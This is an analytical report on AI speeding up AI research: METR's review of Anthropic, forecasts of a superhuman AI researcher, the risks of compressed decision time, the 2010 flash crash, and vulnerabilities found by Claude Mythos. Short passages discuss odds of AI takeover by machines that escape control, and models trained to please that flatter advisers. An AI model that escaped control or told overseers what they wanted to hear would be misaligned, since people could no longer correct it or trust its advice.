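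Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are nearly the same quantities that people estimating r have been short of. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help its competitors go faster, which is plausible. The benchmark trend is the weaker part of the case, and the public has to take METR's word for the rest, including the 80%.

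### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the figure is 1.9 or 2.1 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The policy ties Anthropic's safety measures to what its models can do. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions for reaching the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to run at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

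In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

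Early in November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It cited the overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. The announcement therefore does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

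The two baselines also differ. METR compared the past year with the trend over the preceding nineteen months, which included a slow stretch, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic once improved its models faster than the nineteen-month trend, progress could have doubled by METR's measure but not by the company's. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

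### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress is a much bigger event than it sounds, because AI must speed up the researchers by far more than a factor of two to produce it. She estimates a speedup of about tenfold, reasoning in three steps.

Cotra reasons that a model's ability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its software. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software must have supplied all the extra progress. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If it used to supply two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. The general rule is 1 + 1/s, where s is software's earlier share. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it.

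She then asks how much more work the researchers must be doing. She combines their labour with the computing power for their experiments in a Cobb-Douglas production function, the economist's standard formula for inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights it is:

software progress = labour^½ × computing power for experiments^½

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the progress takes about four times the labour, and tripling it takes about nine times.

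The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, steady hiring and growing computing power were enough to offset this. When progress is faster, the easy discoveries run out sooner, but hiring does not speed up to match. AI therefore has to add more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up reaches about tenfold.

She means it is as if researchers lived through ten days for every day outside the company, and could think, read and type ten times faster. She does not mean that each researcher now has the output of a ten-person team, whose members would get in each other's way.

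Each step is reasonable, but together they magnify any error in the starting figure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, estimates that METR's report implies an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, since METR credits AI with only part of the total. The table applies Cotra's method, without the last adjustment, to several starting points, assuming that software used to supply half of all progress. The final column gives labour a weight of a third instead of a half, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate that computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending.

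| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress | Researchers, equal weights | Researchers, labour weighted a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6 times | 14 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

Every row is within the range that would not have surprised METR, so the method gives anything from about threefold to 25-fold even if the weights are accepted. Cotra herself says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. A safer conclusion is that researchers have sped up by more than model progress has, which must be true as long as computing power has not sped up too. The result is also evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, which holds that no amount of extra labour could even triple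 the pace of software progress.

### Do Anthropic's staff know how much faster they are?

Cotra was struck by how well her tenfold figure agreed with reports from Anthropic's employees, who said in October that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. But Anthropic got its number from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

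METR has criticized Anthropic's surveys before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

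People also seem to be bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools slowed them down by 20%, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), but the programmers thought AI had made them faster.

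Those tools are long out of date, so METR began a larger trial in August 2025. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do without AI, even for some of their tasks, and those who did take part tended not to submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who were running several AI agents at once. METR thinks the resulting estimate is probably a lower bound (METR 2026). The polls may well be too high, and the gap between them and the trial's estimate is large.

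Counting code avoids relying on anyone's opinion, but the counts are hard to convert into research speed. Thomas Kwa, of METR, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers had become. One intuition in that discussion is that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding could only double code output. A 45-fold rise therefore means that researchers now use far more code for each hour of other work.

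It is unclear how much the extra code is worth. One reply to Kwa was that cheap code lets a company test more product ideas, but it still finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Long tasks, short tests and research taste

METR's assessment concerns well-specified tasks, where someone can state in advance what counts as success. Much of AI's improvement in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that works best where a computer can check the answer. Choosing a research direction is different because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

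The same bias affects METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated that its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about twelve hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

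But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, so few tasks were left to distinguish a good model from a better one. Some of the human times for the longest tasks were guesses, because nobody had done the work. The choice of tasks also affects the trend, which came out faster when METR moved to a larger set in January 2026. Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of the doubling time from about five and a half months to four or four and a half.

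The scale also has a subtler problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So a steady line on METR's chart doesn't have to mean steady progress, and some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in the models.

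On 20 November METR published new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR, which designs AI evaluations itself, asked the models to design new ones, and its staff found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

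A different test of judgement had the opposite result a month earlier. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so that the model's coding skill could not affect the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

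The two results are compatible. Measuring how efficiently a researcher uses computing power requires an agreed result to reach, so *TasteVal*'s problems, though open-ended, had to provide one. The models had no such target for a useful new evaluation. They had to work out what METR's staff would want to know, and they couldn't. This suggests that "research taste" includes at least two skills, finding the shortest way to a goal and choosing a worthwhile goal. Machines now seem better than experts at the first but still poor at the second.

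Even the first skill matters a good deal for the pace of progress. If AI can get the same result from less than half the computing power, a laboratory can run more than twice as many useful experiments on its existing chips. This eases the computing bottleneck, which sceptics rely on most. It also slightly weakens Cotra's inference, because better-chosen experiments could explain some of the speed-up she attributes to faster labour.

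### Forecasts and how they have fared

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario makes many specific predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked those for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They were assessing their own forecast, but they published each prediction and its result.

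Overall, the forecasters found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% based on newer data. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. They slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than they predicted.

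METR's time horizon was almost exactly on the scenario's schedule according to the corrected graph, but well behind it according to the original, which contained an error. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The forecasters changed their minds after METR's report appeared. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive by the end of 2028. This roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November, he and his five co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would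 arrive before 2028. The acceleration they inferred from METR's figures put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under their most aggressive model, that acceleration had less than a 4% chance of happening by then.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of dating the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
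| Extend the staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods draw on data from a single company. The second method depends on the Slack polls, the third depends on Anthropic's ratings, and the fourth takes METR's central estimate as given. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, or METR misread it, most of the table would be wrong in the same direction. A weakness in the group's earlier method also remained. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need before it could replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

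Paul Christiano gave even more alarming estimates the following week. He runs the Alignment Research Center, invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and had just joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current course there was a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He put the chance of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the chance within three years at near 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

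The takeover figures are mostly about machines that escape control. The one-in-three figure is more relevant to machines that obey, because a machine able to overthrow a government could do so on its operators' orders. That figure is one expert's judgement rather than a calculation, though he has a better view of the field than most.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people are changing their forecasts too much at once. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He is also puzzled that it took METR's report to convince them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

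Ege Erdil, whose estimate of r for computer chess was below 1, is even more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil sees a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

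## Why would speed be dangerous if the machines do as they are told?

Erdil, the most doubtful of these forecasters, still gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2040, which is soon by the standards of parliaments and courts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that such a pace would be dangerous in itself. They expect machine research to force people to make hugely important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. People would struggle to decide well, they argue, because they would have so little time for each decision, though they don't claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

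### A century of progress in ten years

The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure machine research effort by the number of remote human workers it would take to contribute as much. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of machine researchers by 25 each year. That is growth of 2,400%, compared with 4% for humans, so they describe machine effort as growing 600 times as fast as human effort.

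At this rate, machines would quickly go from doing a trivial share of research to doing most of it. If they did 1% as much research as people this year, they would do 25% as much next year and over six times as much the year after.

Ten times the research effort would not make technology advance ten times as fast. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The authors use a standard formula from the economics of growth that allows for both:

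growth rate of technology = constant × effort^0.75 ÷ technology^2.4

For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as new ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620, so it has to nearly double every year for a decade.

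Machines would do far more than that even in the paper's cautious scenario, which assumes that the largest training runs stop growing once machines match people, that no software loop takes off, and that the other trends slow by about 30%. Machine effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (The paper elsewhere gives the cautious total as ten-billion-fold, but the scenario's growth rates multiply to ten million.) The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and experiments that thinking can't replace, and the scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. The argument therefore does not depend on r being above 1.

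The tenfold fall in costs is based largely on one comparison, between a model from late 2022 and a better one that cost 500 times less within three years. With Tadepalli's newer estimate of efficiency gains, 2.5-fold a year, machine effort would grow only about sixfold a year, which is still faster than in the cautious scenario.

A more serious doubt is that some research has to happen in sequence, however many researchers there are. A footnote in the paper covers the case where progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort would then make technology grow about 13 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. On this assumption, according to the footnote, the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". Such a speedup is plausible but not established, though even thirty years of progress in ten would be outside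 the experience of any current government.

### Technology speeds up and people do not

To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into its first ten years. People land on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

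If everything sped up equally, including thought, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people and their institutions carry on at their old pace. The paper therefore also describes a world in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and agree what to do about it.

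Robert Kennedy (1969), the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days* that if the president's advisers had had to decide within twenty-four hours during the Cuban missile crisis, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". His papers support this. They include a draft speech, quoted in the Belfer Center's *Fifty Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, in which the president would have announced that the air force had already attacked Cuba. Late in the crisis, when a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane, almost all the advisers present at first wanted to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president held them back, and by that morning Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his missiles.

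Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, is not a neutral source. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of his role to it. But his remark about time doesn't depend on who deserves the credit. He also wrote that most great crises do leave time to deliberate, which counts against the argument.

The figure of 31 hours is probably an exaggeration, too. People spent much of the thirteen days talking, sleeping and waiting for letters, and better technology would not have made Khrushchev write ten times faster. But it would have sped up the construction of the missile sites, and the Americans were racing against their completion. The advisers would therefore have had an earlier deadline but needed as much time to think as before.

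### How slowly institutions learn

Many institutions run on fixed schedules. If a century of technical progress happened in a decade, a US president's four-year term would span forty years' worth of change. Schedules don't always loosen in an emergency. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

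The delay has been longer for the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious law on AI so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The law includes duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported the Commission's plan to postpone these duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the dates lawmakers then adopted.

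| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | over 3 years |
| High-risk duties apply, under the original plan | August 2026 | over 5 years |
| High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and lending | December 2027 | over 6½ years |
| High-risk duties apply to AI in products under other EU safety laws | August 2028 | over 7 years |

If progress sped up tenfold, six and a half years would contain 65 years of ordinary progress, as if officials had drafted a rule in 1961 and first applied it in 2026. Even at today's pace, if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, as METR measured, it will grow about thirteenfold during the postponement alone, from the original date to December 2027.

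Some of the delay was deliberate, because companies need time to comply and the Commission wanted simpler rules. The law's prohibitions also took effect earlier. So the timetable shows how long a large democratic body takes when its members feel no great urgency. Such a body could move faster if its members were frightened.

Fear would do less to speed up trial and error. Governments usually learn to regulate something by making a rule, watching it fail and amending it, and people have to live under the rule for a while before its failures show. If each round takes six or seven years, there is time for about fifteen in a century but only one or two in a decade. Nuclear weapons show why the number of rounds matters. In the compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, nuclear close calls come more than once a year on average, which corresponds to more than once a decade in real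 history. After each real close call, the governments involved had a chance to improve their procedures before the next. At ten times the pace, they might barely have finished investigating one before another happened.

### Programs that followed their instructions

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated this "flash crash", and *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their official report. The trading programs involved were crude by today's standards, but they did roughly what their operators wanted, so the crash is a useful small example of controlled machines causing harm together.

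Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took twenty minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours over a similar one.

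High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts. Their programs avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program was instructed to sell faster when trading grew heavier, so it did, although few new buyers had appeared. Its faster selling led to more trading, which caused it to sell faster still.

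At 2:45 the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover. But the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp fall so that a person could assess the situation. People had to work out whether the prices were real, whether their firms could bear the losses, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only a few shares. Others withdrew. With so few firms still trading, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.

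CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, disputed how much blame the fund deserved. It pointed out that the sale was genuine hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract, and under 9% of trading while it lasted. The last figure is weak evidence, because the program sold in proportion to volume and so sped up as volume rose. CME also said its own safeguards had "operated as designed". Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, agreed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. This fits the argument quite well, because each firm had a sensible reason for its instructions, and the crash came from their combination, which nobody had chosen and nobody could have checked in the time available.

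More capable machines might have avoided the crash. A good human broker would have noticed that buyers were missing and telephoned the client, and a superhuman program could do the same in a fraction of a second. But if its client insisted on selling before everyone else did, an obedient program would sell. Better programs could avoid selling by mistake, but clients could still use them to race each other to sell.

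The damage was mostly reversible. That evening the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Within weeks the SEC announced new automatic trading halts, so regulators can act quickly when the remedy is simple. A full understanding took longer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final findings came at the end of September 2010 and the recommendations in February 2011. In September 2013, the CFTC was still discussing automated trading in a notice among its proposed rules (CFTC, 2013).

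### Checking a machine's advice

A controlled machine can still be wrong, or correctly answer a badly chosen question, so a careful minister would want to check its advice before acting. But if the machine can do a month's analysis in an hour, the minister may find it intolerable to spend a week checking the result, particularly when a rival government might not bother.

Robert Kennedy described a fault in human advisers that speed would make harder to catch. He and a cabinet officer once agreed on a recommendation, but minutes later the officer argued fervently to the president for the opposite, because he had noticed which view would be more welcome. Developers who train a machine to please its users could easily build the same habit into it. President Kennedy dealt with flattery by inviting people who disagreed and letting them argue, which took up much of the thirteen days.

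Asking several machines to check each other would often help. But they might share the same errors or work for people with opposing interests, and somebody would still have to judge between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people who know a machine can argue brilliantly for anything might stop listening to machines altogether.

The paper cites some hopeful evidence. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4, a 2023 model, reduced people's belief in various conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The paper also predicts that machines will earn trust by building up a record of good forecasts. This should work for questions that settle quickly. But a forecast about the effects of a new constitution may take ten years to score, which would be too late to be useful in an accelerated decade.

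### Could superhuman advisers solve the problems?

The main reply to these concerns is that anyone with obedient superhuman machines can ask them what to do. If that works, there is little point in worrying about space law or exotic weapons now, because far more capable minds will soon be able to handle such problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They think the others will arise, or the chance to prevent them will pass, before the machines can give advice.

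| Problem | Can it wait for superhuman advisers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | yes | machines will soon search far better than people |
| Nanotechnology | mostly | it probably comes late |
| Settling other star systems | yes, if states agree to hold off | an early agreement would buy time for advice |
| Mass persuasion by machines | no | it may come before machines that can help govern it |
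| A seizure of power | no | less advanced machines may be enough for it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | no | states are setting precedents now |
| A deal between rivals to share power | no | the eventual winner would lose its reason to agree |

A seizure of power is the clearest case. If a small group uses fairly capable machines to take over a country, the superhuman machines that come later will belong to that group. Even if those machines give excellent advice, nobody else will be able to ask them how to restore the old government.

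Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, two rival states might each agree to share power, preferring a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one state is ahead, it has no reason to give anything away. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the same change in incentives would tempt the leader to break an agreement it had already signed. One hope is that machines could one day enforce treaties automatically. That technology might not exist until after the deal has to be made, so an early agreement would have to rely on ordinary methods, such as inspections.

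Some preparations also take people a fixed amount of time. States need years to negotiate a treaty, and the Outer Space Treaty has barely changed in nearly sixty years. Officials need time to learn enough about a subject to understand the advice they receive. Voters and boards can't easily replace a president or a chief executive during an emergency, so the people in charge at the start are likely to make most of the decisions.

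Harmful uses of AI will not necessarily come before protective ones. The same developers will supply both sides, and a model that could help plan a coup could also help investigators uncover it. Much depends on who uses the model first. A trading firm or a conspirator needs nobody's permission, while in March 2025 British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could shorten that delay by changing how they buy and approve software, without waiting for AI to advance. If AI advisers improve as fast as the authors expect, getting them a few months earlier could help a great deal.

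Governments could also agree in advance on when to declare an emergency, since a series of modest advances may never cause alarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest doing so when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Anthropic estimates that AI had automated 26% of its research and development by August 2026. The two measures differ, but a government that wanted to use such a threshold would have to adopt it soon.

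A bolder version of the reply is to let the machines decide. The five-second halt in 2010 worked because no person had to approve it, and some defences, such as those against cyberattacks, may have to work the same way. This removes the delay by removing the human check, and machines with that authority would resemble the "mechanical ministers" that Cade feared nations would feel forced to appoint. Letting machines decide seems reasonable for narrow decisions that people can undo, such as pausing a market. It is much harder to defend for a missile launch or a mass arrest, where a mistake could do harm before anyone had time to review it.

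## What harm could people do with obedient machines before defences catch up?

Haste can lead well-meaning operators into disaster, but thieves, spies and terrorists mean harm from the start. People have always misused powerful tools. The transition makes this worse because of timing. While machines are improving quickly, new ways to attack keep appearing, and defenders can rarely prepare for something they have not yet seen. Meanwhile the new ability spreads from a few companies to anyone who wants it. Attackers can use it freely for:

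period of exposure = time to put a defence in place − time for the ability to reach attackers

If a new ability reaches attackers in six months and a defence against it takes 18, they have a year to use it before the defence is ready. If one such ability appears each year, attackers have, on average, one at a time that nobody can yet defend against. That number rises to four if one appears every three months, even though each ability still goes undefended for only a year.

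### How quickly abilities spread

A company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only while its model runs on its own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, warns that for this reason even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety.

In the newest estimate for computer security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six to seven months before. In August the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated this delay at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On a broader index of ability, Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026, having earlier estimated three. These figures come from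 different tests, so they don't show that the delay is growing.

Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, if their developers tune them to the tests more than other developers do. Attackers would then have to wait somewhat longer than six or seven months for a model equally useful in practice.

A developer can catch up by distillation, which means putting a great many questions to a stronger model and training its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who were distilling their models against their terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese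 Model Theft*, thought the dispute might lead companies to release their models more narrowly.

Restricting access to the model would slow the copying, since nobody can distil a model they can't query, but it would also keep the model away from most defenders. It is unclear how long the delay would last, because the companies that distil models also do their own research.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

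In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop crimes before they happen, no authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly hurt them too. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

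Nick Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear weapon requires materials that are extremely hard to produce. That was luck, since nobody knew it in advance. If physics had allowed anyone to build one in a kitchen, cities would probably not have survived the discovery.

Obedient AI could turn other technologies into black balls by supplying the skill they require. It is not obviously a black ball itself, since most people would use it for harmless things. To use an invented figure, if one person in ten million wanted to kill at random on a huge scale, there would be about 800 such people worldwide. We have been safe from such people largely because hardly any of them could do it. Amodei argues in his January essay that people with the ability to do such harm have tended to lack the motive, because someone with the training and patience to make a biological weapon usually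 has a career and a good deal to lose. A machine that gave a virologist's skill to anyone who asked would also give it to people with the motive.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and worried about relying too much on governance. Bostrom's remedies are obviously dangerous too, since they involve far stronger preventive policing and global government. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because only the devastation itself would decisively confirm it.

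The case for worrying about the transition needs only a much weaker claim, that some attacks will spread before people have had time to build workable defences. If so, the delay before an ability spreads is valuable. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which we know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She agrees with supporters of open models that trying to stop the spread altogether would be draconian and would not work, partly because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. But she points out that giving up on stopping it does nothing to solve the underlying problem of misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had likewise urged more work on helping society adapt,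 alongside efforts to limit what models can do.

An adaptation buffer helps only if somebody notices the new ability, tells the right people, and leaves them enough time to act. Anthropic tried this with computer security in 2026, and the results were mixed.

### Mythos and the pile of unfixed flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let attackers in. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 companies and other organisations that maintain important software, but it did not release the model to the public. Anthropic said that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that it wanted defenders to use them first. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*,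 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the partners had used Mythos to find over ten thousand serious flaws in their own software within about a month. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

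Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw is made public. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found little improvement by the autumn. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total and recorded 15 more fixes. The table's figures come from VulnCheck's analysis, some directly and some through *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

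| Open-source flaws, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Findings on Anthropic's public list | 7,349 |
| Of those, neither duplicates nor withdrawn | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers and still waiting | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the 5,276 had a recorded fix. By then, nearly seven months had passed since the announcement of Mythos, about as long as Epoch AI estimates open-weight models take to catch up. If that estimate is right, this adaptation buffer had more or less run out.

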